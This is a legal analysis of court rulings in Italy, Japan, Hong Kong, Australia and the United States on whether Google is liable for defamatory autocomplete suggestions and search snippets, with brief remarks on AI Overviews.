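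Google challenged the order, and a panel of the Tribunale di Milano (2011) upheld it on 24 March. Cheung's *Defaming by Suggestion* gives the case number as 10847/2011. The panel accepted that the process was automatic and that users' searches determined the results. But it found that Google had deliberately chosen this software for a commercial purpose, to make its search engine easier to use. Google was therefore liable under article 2043 of the Civil Code, the general rule on wrongful harm, for any damaging pairings the software produced, even though it had no wish to harm anyone. The panel reasoned that the software was neutral in the abstract but stopped being neutral when it produced an improper pairing.

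The panel described Google as a host but held that this did not help Google, because A.B. was complaining about a pairing made by its software and not about stored material. The BGH later relied on a similar distinction, although it went further and called the suggestions Google's own content. Accounts of the panel's ruling often get Google's classification wrong. The intellectual property blog IPKat (2013), for example, reports that the judges treated Google as a content provider.

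The panel also rejected Google's argument that any bad impression would vanish as soon as people read the search results, which contained nothing offensive about A.B. The judges said many people would not click on the suggestion and would be left only with the suspicion. They thought Google was assuming an experienced user who could weigh up everything on the internet, and that such users were a minority. They added that Google's difficulties in filtering words in advance were irrelevant, because A.B. wanted only one pairing removed after a complaint.

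A court in Pinerolo, near Turin, took nearly the opposite view in 2012. Google had suggested "arrestato" (arrested) and "indagato" (under investigation) alongside the name of a businessman who had never been either. According to MediaLaws' *A New Italian Decision on Google Suggest and Defamation*, the judge held that the pairing showed only that users had recently searched to find out whether he had been arrested or investigated. In the judge's view, it was closer to a question than a statement. Karapapa and Borghi add that the judge thought a question could be defamatory only if it implied something untrue and was rhetorical or malicious. The judge also thought even inexperienced users would learn the truth from the search results.

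This describes the earlier users' searches better than it describes what the next user sees. People who typed "arrestato" were asking a question, but someone who typed only the name did not ask it. The judge's answer assumes that person will click through to the results, which the Milan panel had considered unlikely. The Pinerolo court also treated Google as a host, but concluded that this protected it from liability.

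The Milan court changed direction in March 2013. The claimants were a man and the charitable foundation named after him, and the suggestions included "setta" (sect), "plagio" (brainwashing) and "truffa" (fraud). A single judge, Angela Bernardini, refused an interim order on 25 March. WILMap's *Paoletti et all v. Google, 68306/12* quotes her finding that Google had not structured, organised or influenced the results. She classed Google as a caching provider, a service that stores information temporarily to pass it on. On her reading, such a provider has to remove unlawful material only when a court or other authority tells it to.

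Classifying autocomplete as caching is hard to defend. A cache speeds up delivery of material the user has asked for, whereas autocomplete suggests phrases the user has not asked for. It is also odd to refuse a court order on the ground that a provider may wait for one before acting, since the claimants were asking the judge to issue that order. The European rules on caching expressly allow courts to order a provider to end an infringement.

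On 23 May, nine days after the BGH's ruling, the Milan court ruled partly against Google on what seem to be the same facts. Karapapa and Borghi report that the court called Google an "active" host, more involved than a passive intermediary though not a content provider, and denied it the hosting protection. The court said that two words can convey an idea without forming a complete sentence. It found that a foundation's name beside "setta" (sect) immediately conveyed that the foundation was a sect, but that a man's name beside the same word was less definite, since he might be a member, a critic or a victim.

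### Japan: liability reversed on appeal

The Tokyo District Court ruled against Google twice over suggestions that linked a man's name to crimes. *Injury by Algorithm* (Ghatnekar, 2013) cites a March 2012 report of the first order, which required changes to autocomplete. The second, in April 2013, required Google to pay damages. Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code makes people liable for negligent as well as intentional harm, so the claimant did not have to show that anyone at Google meant to defame him.

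The Tokyo High Court reversed the District Court's 2013 judgment in 2014, so that judgment is no longer good evidence that Japanese law requires an operator to pay damages for a suggestion. Cheung's 2015 chapter still lists Japan alongside Italy as a country whose courts had held Google liable.

### What the statutes explain

The Press Act explains most of the difference between the French and German results. German injunctions do not depend on fault, so the BGH did not need to find that Google had meant to accuse R.S. of anything. Once the Paris court applied the Civil Code instead of the Press Act, it reached a result similar to the BGH's and faulted Google for ignoring a complaint. Unlike the BGH, the Paris judges also blamed Google for explaining its suggestions badly, a failing that existed before anyone complained.

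Differences in statute cannot explain the disagreements within France, where judges applied the same Press Act, or within Italy, where they applied the same Civil Code and rules on intermediaries. Judges who ruled against Google focused on its decision to build and run autocomplete, while those who ruled for it focused on the moment a phrase appeared, when nobody at Google was choosing anything. The moment of display matters if the court has to decide whether Google insulted someone, but the decision to run the feature matters more if it has to decide who should put the harm right. The choice between these views matters much less after a complaint, because by then someone at Google knows about the phrase and can delete it.

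| Ruling | Did the phrase have meaning? | Whose words? | Did intention matter? | What did the court order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Cour de cassation, 2013 | Literally yes, but Google intended none beyond a search aid | Not an expression of Google's will | Yes, and automation excluded it | Nothing against Google |
| France, Paris court, October 2013 | Yes | A machine's output, for which Google was responsible | Not for negligence | Removal and 4,000 euros in damages |
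| Italy, Milan, 2011 and May 2013 | Yes, though in 2013 "setta" had a clear meaning only for the foundation | A pairing made by Google's software | No, according to the 2011 panel | Removal in 2011, a partial order in 2013 |
| Italy, Pinerolo 2012 and Milan March 2013 | A question, according to Pinerolo | Users' searches, passed on by Google | Yes, according to Pinerolo | Nothing |
| Japan, Tokyo, 2012 to 2014 | Damaging enough for the District Court to act | The District Court held Google responsible | Negligence was enough | Changes in 2012 and damages in 2013; the High Court reversed the 2013 judgment in 2014 |

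## When is a search company a publisher in Hong Kong and Australia?

Common-law judges ask whether the search company is a "publisher", a term broad enough that a claimant does not have to prove that a suggestion expresses Google's own view. The parties usually dispute whether a company takes part in publishing words that its software displays without human review, and whether a complaint changes the answer.

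### The English starting point

Metropolitan International Schools sold distance-learning courses in computer game design. Users of a web forum accused it of fraud, and Google showed a snippet that put the company's name next to the word "scam". The company sued the forum's operator and Google. In July 2009 Mr Justice Eady held in the English High Court that Google was not a publisher of the snippet.

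According to Cheung, the judge first considered Google's state of mind. In his view, a publisher must have some awareness of the words or accept some responsibility for them, and nobody at Google was involved when a user ran a search. He thought Google was even more innocent than someone compiling a library catalogue, who at least thinks about the entries, and he called it a "facilitator". He also thought Google could not effectively stop the snippet from appearing.

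That reasoning suits search results better than suggestions, because a snippet responds to words the user chose, and Google cannot control what people type.

Commentators also disagree about what Eady decided about Google's position after a complaint. Cheung reads him as clearing Google both before and after notice. Justice Blue, an Australian judge, read him more narrowly in a passage quoted in *Google liable for defamation through search and autocomplete features* (Sookman, 2015). On Blue's reading, Eady held that Google was not a publisher before notice, or afterwards while it was taking reasonable steps to remove the snippet, but did not decide what would happen if Google refused. The narrower reading is more useful here because people suing over autocomplete suggestions have mostly done so after a refusal.

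*Tamiz v Google* (2013) concerned anonymous comments on a blog that Google hosted. The English Court of Appeal compared Google to the golf club in *Byrne v Deane* (1937), which had left a defamatory verse on its wall and so could be taken to endorse it. The court thought a host arguably becomes a publisher in the same way if it leaves a comment up for too long after a complaint. Tamiz still lost, because few people were likely to have read the comments in the short time when Google could have been liable for them.

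Parliament then passed the Defamation Act 2013. Section 10 generally stops a claimant from suing anyone other than the author, editor or commercial publisher unless suing one of them is not reasonably practicable. An autocomplete suggestion has no author whom the claimant could practicably sue, so section 10 would probably not block the claim. A judge would then still have to decide whether Google had published the suggestion, although Cheung thinks the Act spares English judges from deciding who is a publisher.

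### Hong Kong's stricter rule

Hong Kong's highest court rejected the English approach in 2013. *Oriental Press v Fevaworks* concerned the Golden Forum, a discussion site that received up to 5,000 posts an hour and had two staff who checked it for six to eight hours a day. The Court of Final Appeal thought the golf club was a poor comparison because the forum's operators encouraged people to post and earned advertising money from the traffic. It held that they published every post from the moment it appeared.

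The Golden Forum's operators could still use the defence of innocent dissemination, which is open only to a secondary publisher. The court defined a first or main publisher as one who knows the substance of what it is publishing and can control whether it appears. Any other publisher escapes liability if it proves that it did not know of the libel, that nothing should have alerted it, and that it was not careless in failing to know. It keeps the defence if it removes the words promptly once it finds out. The operators were liable for one post, which they left up for about eight months after a complaint, but not for two others that they removed quickly.

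Suppose a search engine starts suggesting "jane doe fraud" in January and Jane Doe complains in March. Under the English approach, the operator did not publish the phrase to people who saw it in January, but in Hong Kong it did and must prove that it was not careless. The difference usually does not change the result, but it could if the operator knew in January that its filter was missing such accusations.

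*Internet intermediaries Liability in Defamation* (2020), a competition essay on the website of the Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong, argues for the English approach over the Hong Kong rule, which it says treats people who have done nothing wrong as publishers. It also warns that operators may avoid checking content, because checking could give them the knowledge and control of a main publisher. The warning is plausible, but the Golden Forum did check its posts and still counted as a secondary publisher.

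### Albert Yeung and the triads

Albert Yeung, a Hong Kong businessman who founded a company that manages film and music stars, sued Google over its autocomplete suggestions. When users typed his name in English or Chinese, Google suggested "triad" and the names of two triad gangs, "Sun Yee On" and "14K", the South China Morning Post reported in *Hong Kong tycoon can sue Google over 'autocomplete' search suggestions, court rules*. Yeung sought compensation and an order to remove the suggestions.

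Google Inc was an American company, so he needed the court's permission to serve the claim abroad. To get it, he had to show a "good arguable case", which is well short of proving that he would probably win. Google asked the court to cancel the permission, and on 5 August 2014 Deputy Judge Marlene Ng refused. She held that there was a good arguable case that Google was a publisher, according to Inforrm's *Law and Media Occasional Summer Round Up* (2014). The newspaper reported her ruling less exactly, as saying that Google could legally be regarded as one.

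Google's barrister, Gerard McCoy, argued that Google was "a mere passive facilitator" because the algorithm needed no human input and Google had no control over what people had searched for or written on the web. The judge answered that Google "recombines" and "aggregates" that material and turns it into something new. Cheung reports that the judge also pointed to 516 improvements Google had made to its search engine in one year, and to its practice of removing some material by hand. Under the Hong Kong rule, Google could be a publisher if it had intentionally helped to convey the words, even if it did not know they were defamatory.

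Ng's description may exaggerate what the software does, since many people may have typed "albert yeung triad" in exactly that form. But her conclusion does not depend on the software recombining what users typed. Someone who picks ten phrases out of millions and shows them to the public has helped to convey them, even if each is an exact copy.

Google asked for permission to appeal. The Hong Kong Court of First Instance's decision of 29 October, *Dr Yeung, Sau Shing Albert v Google Inc* (2014), shows that the judge had settled little. She now wrote that Google might "arguably (but not necessarily or definitively)" be said to deal with content. McCoy complained that she was making Google a victim of its own success, because the work that improved its suggestions also made it look like a publisher. He added that Google's power to edit results by hand was irrelevant. She was not persuaded by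 this second argument, and noted that Google was already handling removal requests on a massive scale after a European ruling earlier that year.

The evidence of publication was also thin. The only people known to have seen the suggestions were staff in Yeung's IT department and at his law firm. Ng held only that wider publication was an open question of fact, and that a court might infer it from Yeung's fame, people's habit of googling one another and the ease of using the feature. An architect like Jane Doe could not rely on fame and might need a client to testify. Ng did not decide what the suggestions meant, because Google did not dispute, for this application, that they were defamatory.

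The judge gave Google permission to appeal because the law was new and courts in other countries disagreed, although she was not convinced that Google had a reasonable prospect of winning on whether it was a publisher. No appeal judgment or trial verdict seems to have followed. The 2020 essay gives the permission to appeal as the last step in the case, so Yeung's claim probably ended without a ruling on whether Google had defamed him.

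If the case had gone to trial, the judge would have had to decide whether Google was a main or a secondary publisher. Cheung thinks neither category fits. The suggestions appear exactly as Google's engineers intend, which makes Google look like a main publisher, but main publishers cannot plead innocent dissemination, so Google would have to switch the feature off. Treating Google as a secondary publisher gives a more workable result but understates its part in choosing the words. She adds that Ng, who hinted that Google could plead innocent dissemination, risked appearing to have reasoned backwards from the outcome. Under the Fevaworks test, however, Google has a reasonable claim to be a secondary publisher, because the test covers knowledge as well as control, and nobody at Google knows the content of a particular suggestion until someone complains.

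In 2018 Hong Kong's Court of Appeal did let a claim over Google's search results go ahead, but that ruling, too, only allowed the claimants to serve papers abroad. Lau, in *Google faces libel suit in Hong Kong for 'white powder' search result*, reports that lawyers for the Oriental Press Group had searched in Chinese for "white powder newspaper" ("white powder" is slang for heroin) and found the group's titles in the results. The claim therefore concerned a damaging phrase that the lawyers had typed themselves.

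### Two Australian claimants

Milorad Trkulja, a Melbourne music promoter, sued Google because searches for his name brought up images and an article that connected him with serious crime. In 2012 a jury found that Google had published the material but was protected by innocent dissemination until he complained. Trkulja won 200,000 Australian dollars. Google argued that the trial judge, Justice Beach, had misdirected the jury on publication. Beach disagreed, reasoning that Google meant its search engine to work as it did, just as a newsagent means to distribute a newspaper without wishing to defame anyone. The verdict was about search results, although the case is often cited on autocomplete.

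In August 2014, a week after the first Yeung ruling, Justice McCallum of New South Wales agreed with Eady. She held in *Bleyer v Google* that Google could not be liable as a publisher of automated results, at least before it had notice of them. Bleyer could name only three people who had seen the results, and McCallum stopped the case because its cost was far out of proportion to what was at stake.

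Janice Duffy's case did involve an autocomplete suggestion. Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, had complained online about psychics she had consulted. Other people then attacked her on the website Ripoff Report, and Google's results for her name repeated the attacks. Users who typed her name also saw the suggestion "janice duffy psychic stalker". Google refused her first request to remove the results, later removed some of them, and left the suggestion in place.

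Skinner (2015), in *Case Law, Australia*, separately sets out Justice Blue's reasoning on the snippets, the linked pages and the suggestion in his ruling of 27 October 2015. For the snippets, Justice Blue held that it makes no difference whether a person composes words or programs a machine to compose them. Google became a secondary publisher once it had notice and a reasonable time to act, because any snippets still up after that were there through human action or inaction and not just the machine. He also held that Google republished the attacks on Duffy posted on Ripoff Report, because the snippet called her a stalker and linked to the full story.

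He treated the suggestion in much the same way. Google's programs had generated the words, and it did not matter that they based them on users' earlier searches. Google would be a publisher if it failed to remove the phrase within a reasonable time after notice. He set that time at about a month, partly because Google offered no evidence of how long removal takes.

Google also argued that the defence of innocent dissemination protected it until it knew, or should have known, that the words were false. Blue rejected this, holding that a secondary publisher loses the defence when it knows of the defamatory words, even if it does not know whether they are true. Once Duffy complained, Google therefore had about a month to remove the phrase or risk having to prove in court that she stalked psychics.

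It is less clear what Blue thought the suggestion meant. Skinner reports that Blue held Google liable for it, and WILMap's *Supreme Court of South Australia, Google Inc v Duffy* reports the same. But in Trkulja's later case, the Victorian Court of Appeal cited Blue's findings on Duffy's suggestion to support its view that Trkulja's could not be defamatory. The court would probably not have done so if Blue had clearly found that the phrase accused Duffy of stalking. Duffy's case is therefore good authority that Google published a suggestion after notice, but it is doubtful whether it establishes that the phrase was defamatory.

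The 2017 appeal left Duffy's 100,000 dollars in place but added little on autocomplete suggestions. Tomlinson (2017), in *Case Law, Australia*, lists autocomplete among the issues, but the reasoning he quotes concerns snippets and linked pages. Google argued that it could not have intended to publish any particular snippet when there were 60 trillion webpages and 100 billion searches a month. Chief Justice Kourakis replied that Google "intended its search engine to do what it programmed it to do" and that it designs the program "which authors the words of the snippet paragraph". The second remark overstates Google's role in a snippet, which is mostly copied from someone else's page, but it fairly describes a program that writes an AI Overview. Kourakis still classed Google as a secondary publisher because it could not in practice review the snippets before users saw them.

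### What the High Court decided in 2018

Trkulja sued again over what Google displayed between December 2012 and March 2014, and this time his claim covered autocomplete suggestions. Typing "michael trk" produced "michael trkulja criminal" and "michael trkulja underworld", and a search for "milorad trkulj" brought up his name beside that of Tony Mokbel, a notorious Melbourne criminal. In January 2013, after he complained, Google blocked some suggestions on its Australian site without admitting liability.

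The Victorian Court of Appeal threw the claim out in 2016 because it had no real prospect of success, holding that nothing he complained of could be defamatory. On suggestions, the court relied on Blue's findings in Duffy's case and on Google's written evidence that a user's earlier searches strongly influence the suggestions.

In *Trkulja v Google LLC* (2018), the High Court of Australia unanimously restored the claim, deciding only that it could go to trial. The judges said it was "strongly arguable" that Google was a publisher, so the Hong Kong essay is wrong to report that they found it to be one. They thought the Court of Appeal should not have tried to settle the point, because Google had not yet handed over its internal documents and Trkulja had had no real chance to cross-examine its witnesses.

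The judges said very little about autocomplete suggestions. They held that the Court of Appeal was wrong to borrow Blue's findings, which were based on the evidence in a different trial. Most of their reasoning about meaning concerned the image results, where a photograph of Trkulja appeared among photographs of murderers. They concluded that some of the material could convey a criminal connection, but they did not examine each suggestion. They also did not ask whether suggestions might differ from search results on the issue of publication.

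The Australian High Court's approach to meaning helps claimants who sue over suggestions. The German judges had interpreted suggestions themselves, without polling users. The High Court thought that people's understanding of how Google produces its results may vary widely, and that evidence at trial might be needed to show what ordinary users know. Until then, a judge should assume a casual reader who is prone to "loose thinking" and quick to draw a damaging conclusion. Such a reader could easily take "michael trkulja criminal" as information about him.

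Google argued, and the Court of Appeal agreed, that if such results are defamatory, a great many people have been defamed, including the actors and lawyers whose pictures appeared beside those of the criminals. The High Court accepted that this might follow, but said such cases may depend less on what the results mean than on whether the search company can prove innocent dissemination.

Australia also provides that defence by statute. Section 32 of the uniform Defamation Acts protects a "subordinate distributor" that neither knew nor should have known that the matter was defamatory. To qualify, a company must not be the author, originator or first distributor, and must have had no capacity to exercise editorial control before first publication. A newsagent meets these conditions. Google can argue that it cannot review each autocomplete suggestion in advance, but its filter already blocks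 many phrases before anyone sees them, and a claimant would call that editorial control. The company behind a chatbot would find it harder to qualify, because nobody else has written or distributed the sentence before it reaches the user.

### Defteros and the plain link

George Defteros was a Melbourne lawyer who had represented gangland figures. Police charged him with conspiracy to murder in 2004, but prosecutors later dropped the case. A newspaper article about his arrest remained online, and Google's results for his name linked to it. Defteros asked Google to remove the result, and it refused.

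Justice Richards held at trial that Google had published the article. Mondaq's *Google liable for publishing search results and newspaper webpages* explains that she considered the link instrumental in communicating the article, which a user could read "a few clicks later". She awarded 40,000 dollars. In August 2022 the High Court reversed her decision by five votes to two. The majority held that Google had only helped users reach something the newspaper had written and published, and had not taken part in communicating it. The two dissenting judges thought Google did take part, because its whole business was to help people read such pages.

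The ruling is limited because Defteros sued over the article, and nobody claimed that the title and extract in Google's results were themselves defamatory. The majority also left open cases in which a search company does more than list a page, such as by displaying a paid link or wording that encourages users to click.

Duffy soon won such a case. In 2023, a South Australian judge ruled for her in a second lawsuit, over results that Google continued to show. According to Clayton Utz's *Defamatory Google search results make it liable once again*, the judge found that the snippets, which described Duffy as a stalker and someone to be wary of, were likely to "entice" users to open the linked pages. Google had also ranked them prominently, so it was a secondary publisher. An autocomplete suggestion might entice users even more, because it proposes a search they had not planned to make.

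The reasons in *Defteros* do not easily extend to text that the operator composes, because they depend on the link being on Google's page and the article being on someone else's. If an AI Overview contains the sentence "Jane Doe was convicted of fraud" and links to a report of her acquittal, *Defteros* may protect the link. But the false sentence appears only on Google's page, where a user can read it without clicking anything. The operator could still argue that it was merely responding to a request, as the majority said of search results, but that argument is weak because a newsagent also hands over a newspaper on request and is still a secondary publisher.

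### The Australian exemption for search engines

Australian governments had begun reforming the law before *Defteros*, and they went further than the High Court. The Defamation Amendment Act 2023 of New South Wales, in force since 1 July 2024, exempts search engine providers from liability for search results and the pages they link to. Several other states and territories have adopted the same model law. The exemption applies only if the provider's role is limited to providing an automated process for users to generate the results, and it does not cover results that someone has paid to promote. It applies even if the provider knew that the material was defamatory. Snippets like those in Duffy's case would probably be exempt today, even after repeated complaints.

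The exemption depends on its definition of a search result, which covers only something that identifies a webpage by its title, a hyperlink, or an extract or image from the page.

| What the user sees | Does the exemption cover it? |
|---|---|
| The title of a news article, a link and two lines copied from it | Yes, unless someone paid for its position |
| The suggestion "jane doe fraud" | Probably not, because it proposes a search and identifies no webpage |
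| A sentence about Jane Doe that a model wrote for an AI Overview | Probably not, because it is not an extract from a page |
| A source link under that sentence | Arguably yes, if a court considers the link separately |

A search result must be *limited* to identifying a webpage, and an AI Overview states facts in new words, even if it also helps users to find webpages. The definition therefore treats Google's features differently depending on whose words they display. A claimant in Duffy's position could lose over the snippets and still sue over the suggestion "janice duffy psychic stalker", even though the snippets contained far more damaging detail.

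The same reforms created another defence, for "digital intermediaries", which an operator might use for an autocomplete suggestion. The operator must offer an easy way to complain and, after a proper complaint, take reasonable steps within seven days to prevent access to the material. Seven days is much less than the month Blue allowed, but the defence gives operators a clear procedure. It is not open to the author, originator or poster of the material. Google could plausibly argue that it did not originate "jane doe fraud", because users typed the phrase first. That argument would be much harder to make about an AI-generated paragraph that no user or website had written.

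## Why have such claims failed in the United States?

No American court appears to have held a search engine liable for an autocomplete suggestion, though the few people who sued lost for different reasons. Section 230 bars most claims over material that came from someone else, so an American court can dismiss a case at the outset based on who originated the phrase. An Australian court usually considers that question only when it reaches the defences. But the clearest Section 230 ruling on suggestions is one sentence in an unpublished opinion.

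### Information provided by another

Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". A search engine counts as an online service, and a defamation claim almost by definition requires treating it as a publisher. The dispute is therefore about whether someone other than the search engine provided the information.

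Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" on the internet. Because of the words "in part", one statement can have two content providers, and a company that helped develop it can lose its protection even if a user wrote most of it.

In *Zeran v America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 still protects a company after it receives a complaint, and other courts have followed that ruling. Suppose Jane Doe sends a search engine proof that she never committed fraud, and the company keeps suggesting "jane doe fraud" for years. Her complaint would be the basis of her case in Germany or Australia, but it would not help her under Section 230, provided the phrase counts as someone else's information.

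The leading case on what counts is *Fair Housing Council v Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. To join, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and they had to choose their answers from drop-down menus that the company had written. Housing groups argued that this was unlawful discrimination. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 did not protect the questions, the menu answers or the search filters based on them. Users had clicked on the answers, but the company had written the options and required a choice. The court did protect a blank box for additional comments, where users wrote whatever they liked. (The company won in the end. In 2012 the same court held that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.)

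This case established the test of whether a service "materially contributed" to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting a user's spelling does not count. But the court said that an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art loses protection, because the edit turns an innocent message into a libel.

An autocomplete list looks like a Roommates.com menu, but users supply most of its entries and don't have to pick one. The Ninth Circuit also remarked that ordinary search engines play no part in developing unlawful searches, and later judges have relied on that remark to protect search engines.

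### Beverly Stayart's three lawsuits

Beverly Stayart, a genealogist and animal-rights campaigner from Wisconsin, searched for her own name in 2008 and found it in snippets from spam pages that advertised sex drugs and pornography. She sued search companies three times, but never for defamation.

Beverly Stayart's first suit concerned search result snippets rather than autocomplete suggestions. She accused Yahoo of falsely implying that she endorsed the products mentioned in them. In *Beverly Stayart v. Yahoo! Inc* (2009), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin dismissed that claim because she did not use her name commercially. He also reasoned that Section 230 protected Yahoo because it had displayed the text but not created it.

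The other two suits did involve a suggestion, "bev stayart levitra", which both Yahoo and Google offered. Levitra is a drug for erectile dysfunction. Stayart accused the companies of using her name for advertising without consent. Framing the claim this way could help her avoid Section 230, which does not limit intellectual property law, though courts disagree about whether that exception includes a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name. But she had to show that the companies were using her name to advertise.

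The federal court dismissed the second Yahoo suit because Stayart's claim was not worth the $75,000 required for it to hear the case. In *Stayart v. Google Inc* (2011), Judge Adelman described Section 230 as an obstacle that she was trying to get around. He then dismissed the claim because she had not explained how anyone could profit from linking her name to the drug. In *Bev Stayart Racks Up Two More Losses*, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes another ruling, from August 2011, which held that displaying "search suggestions" was not misappropriation because it used her name to communicate information. That ruling did not decide whether suggestions can be defamatory or who provides them.

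On appeal in the Google case, Judge Williams (2013), in *Beverly Stayart v. Google Incorporated*, held that the phrase was a matter of public interest, mainly because Stayart had already sued Yahoo over it. She added that any use of the name was incidental, since "levitra" was apparently the word that triggered the advertisements. Her opinion does not mention Section 230. She correctly explained that suggestions come from users' queries, whereas Adelman had written that Google was merely reporting its search of other websites. The difference matters under Section 230 because a person typing a query, unlike a website's author, is not publishing anything.

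### Obado and Hingston

Dennis Obado sued nearly 20 defendants, including Google and Yahoo, for $500 million. Most of his complaint concerned blog posts that appeared in search results, but he also objected to suggested search terms that linked his name with "criminal". Judge Pisano dismissed all the claims under Section 230 in *Obado v. Magedson et al* (2014). He wrote that automatically generated terms show "only that other websites and users have connected plaintiff's name with certain terms", so a search engine that displays them is still protected.

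Pisano's only authority for this was Adelman's ruling against Stayart, which had mentioned Section 230 in passing but decided the case on another ground. His sentence also conflates two questions. The first is about meaning: whether a phrase tells readers only that others have searched for it. The Cologne appeal court had agreed with him on this, but the BGH had not. The second, on which Section 230 depends, is whether somebody else provided the phrase.

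Commentators differ over how much the case decided. Goldman (2015), in *Catching Up on Section 230 Cases From the Past 18 Months*, calls it a significant Section 230 ruling even though Obado had no lawyer. Popyer (2016), in *Cache-22*, says it did not squarely address liability for autocomplete. The court's sentence on autocomplete is direct enough to count as a ruling, but a weak one, because no lawyer argued the other side. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Dennis Obado v. Ed Magedson* (2015), but its opinion is not binding precedent and does not discuss suggestions separately.

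Guy Hingston's case was a better test, but it ended before any ruling. Hingston, a cancer surgeon in New South Wales, sued Google in California in December 2012 over the suggestion "guy hingston bankrupt". He said he was not bankrupt and had lost patients and financial backers because of the phrase. He sued for "false light", a claim close to defamation that covers false implications as well as false statements. He withdrew the suit on 7 March 2013 but remained free to file it again (MediaPost, *Doctor Withdraws Lawsuit About Google's Autocomplete Suggestions*). He told reporters he preferred to concentrate on surgery (Newcastle Herald, *Australian doctor withdraws lawsuit against Google*).

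Hingston might well have lost even without Section 230. Hermes argued in *Filing Lawsuits in the United States over Google Autocomplete is...*, written while the case was pending, that a shared name may not identify the claimant. His own name brought up "jeff hermes merck" because a different Jeff Hermes had a connection with the drug company. He also argued that a search term asserts no fact and shows at most that someone once thought the search worth making. The first objection would be weak against a surgeon who could show that patients had taken the phrase to mean him. The BGH rejected the second argument two months after Hingston gave up.

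### O'Kroley and the three dots

A Google result for Colin O'Kroley showed the words "indecency with a child", then three dots, then the name of his own lawsuit. He had never been involved in a child-indecency case. A service that summarised Texas court decisions had listed his case directly after one, and the snippet ran the two entries together. He sued for $19.2 trillion, also without a lawyer.

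Judge Sutton (2016), in *Colin O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc, et al*, ruled for Google under Section 230. He held that Google performed ordinary editorial acts when it removed spaces, changed the font and kept the result up after O'Kroley complained. O'Kroley's best argument was that the dots in the search result falsely linked him to a crime, but Sutton answered that Google had not added them, because they were already in a Texas service's preview.

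Sutton did not have to decide whether Google would have been immune if its software had joined two distant passages with its own ellipsis. O'Kroley could have argued that Google had then contributed materially to the false impression. Google could have replied that shortening a page is a normal function of a search engine, which Sutton said does not count as developing content. The Texas service had listed both cases accurately, so O'Kroley had no author to sue instead. American courts often justify Section 230 by pointing out that the victim can still sue whoever wrote the falsehood, but that is little help when the damaging meaning appears only in the search engine's display.

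| Case | What the claimant objected to | Why the case ended | Did a court rule on suggestions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayart v Yahoo, first suit (2009) | Snippets from spam pages | No commercial use of her name; Section 230 as a further reason | No |
| Stayart v Yahoo, second suit, and v Google (2011 to 2013) | "bev stayart levitra" | Too little money at stake against Yahoo; no unlawful advertising use by Google | Only on the use of her name |
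| Hingston v Google (2013) | "guy hingston bankrupt" | He withdrew | No |
| Obado v Magedson (2014) | Blog posts in search results, and search terms | Section 230 | Yes, in one sentence |
| O'Kroley v Fastcase (2016) | A misleading snippet | Section 230 | No |

### Do users "provide" a suggestion?

Hermes thought Section 230 would defeat Hingston's claim because suggestions are the "unadulterated" words of other users. On this view, someone else paired Jane Doe's name with "fraud", and Google only decided whom to show it to. Section 230 protects the traditional work of a publisher, which includes deciding what to display. Pisano cited a California ruling that making a statement more visible does not change its message.

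In an advertising case with a similar outcome, Google's keyword tool had suggested the trademark "styrotrim" to the trademark owner's competitors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reports that the court called the tool "neutral" and protected it because advertisers could accept or reject its suggestions. The comparison with autocomplete is imperfect because a suggestion like "jane doe fraud" can damage Jane Doe as soon as someone reads it, whereas a keyword harms nobody unless an advertiser uses it.

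A claimant could argue that Section 230 does not cover autocomplete suggestions because users have not "provided" their searches for publication. In *Batzel v Smith* (2003), the operator of a website about stolen art had published an email accusing a lawyer of owning looted paintings, and its sender said he had never meant it for publication. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 applies only if a reasonable person in the operator's position would have thought the material was meant for the internet. Someone who types "jane doe fraud" into a search box is asking a private question. Google could reply that it tells users their searches feed its suggestions, and that the statute does not expressly require an intention to publish, but few people think of a search as a contribution to a public list.

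The claimant could also argue that Google changes what the words convey when it shows one user's question to people who had not asked it. If the BGH was right that users expect suggestions to be relevant and so read a connection into them, part of the harmful meaning comes from Google's selection, and Google has arguably contributed to it. Hermes and Pisano, however, thought the phrase means only that somebody searched for it. In that case, the claimant has no false statement to sue over.

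This argument would also apply to ordinary search results, since a high ranking implies relevance too, and American courts have repeatedly protected search engines for their rankings. Most of these courts would probably also protect a suggestion that repeats a common query exactly. The case for protection is much weaker if the program composes the phrase itself, or shortens "jane doe cleared of fraud" to "jane doe fraud", which is close to deleting the word "not".

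The Third Circuit, which upheld the dismissal of Obado's case in 2015, gave claimants some help in *Anderson v TikTok* (2024). A child had died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" after TikTok's software recommended videos of it. According to Gray and Block's *Beyond the Search Bar*, the court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not protect them. But the court stressed that TikTok had shown the video without the child requesting it, and said that a video found through search might be different. An autocomplete suggestion falls between the two, since the user typed a name but not the accusation. Other federal appeals courts have treated recommending content as part of publishing it, so the result could depend on where the claimant sues.

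Popyer accepts that a court could reasonably find that Google helps to create or develop its suggestions, but argues that Google should be liable only if it took active steps to induce the spread of defamatory material. Popyer fears that wider liability would force Google to rework autocomplete or abandon it. That fear looks exaggerated, because Google still offers the feature in Germany more than 13 years after the BGH's ruling. But in Germany, Google generally has a duty to act only after it receives notice, and an American court that found Section 230 inapplicable would still have to decide what counted as negligence.

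A 2023 bill by Senator Marco Rubio could have settled the matter, but it did not pass. According to Gray and Block, it would have treated platforms as content providers for information they amplify by algorithm, which could well have covered autocomplete suggestions.

### The Supreme Court hearing in Gonzalez v Google

The Supreme Court had a chance to clarify Section 230 in 2023. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student who died in the Islamic State attacks on Paris in 2015, had sued Google because YouTube recommended the group's videos. According to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report*, the family argued that hosting a video and recommending it are separate acts, and that someone who recommends content is more like a reviewer than a publisher.

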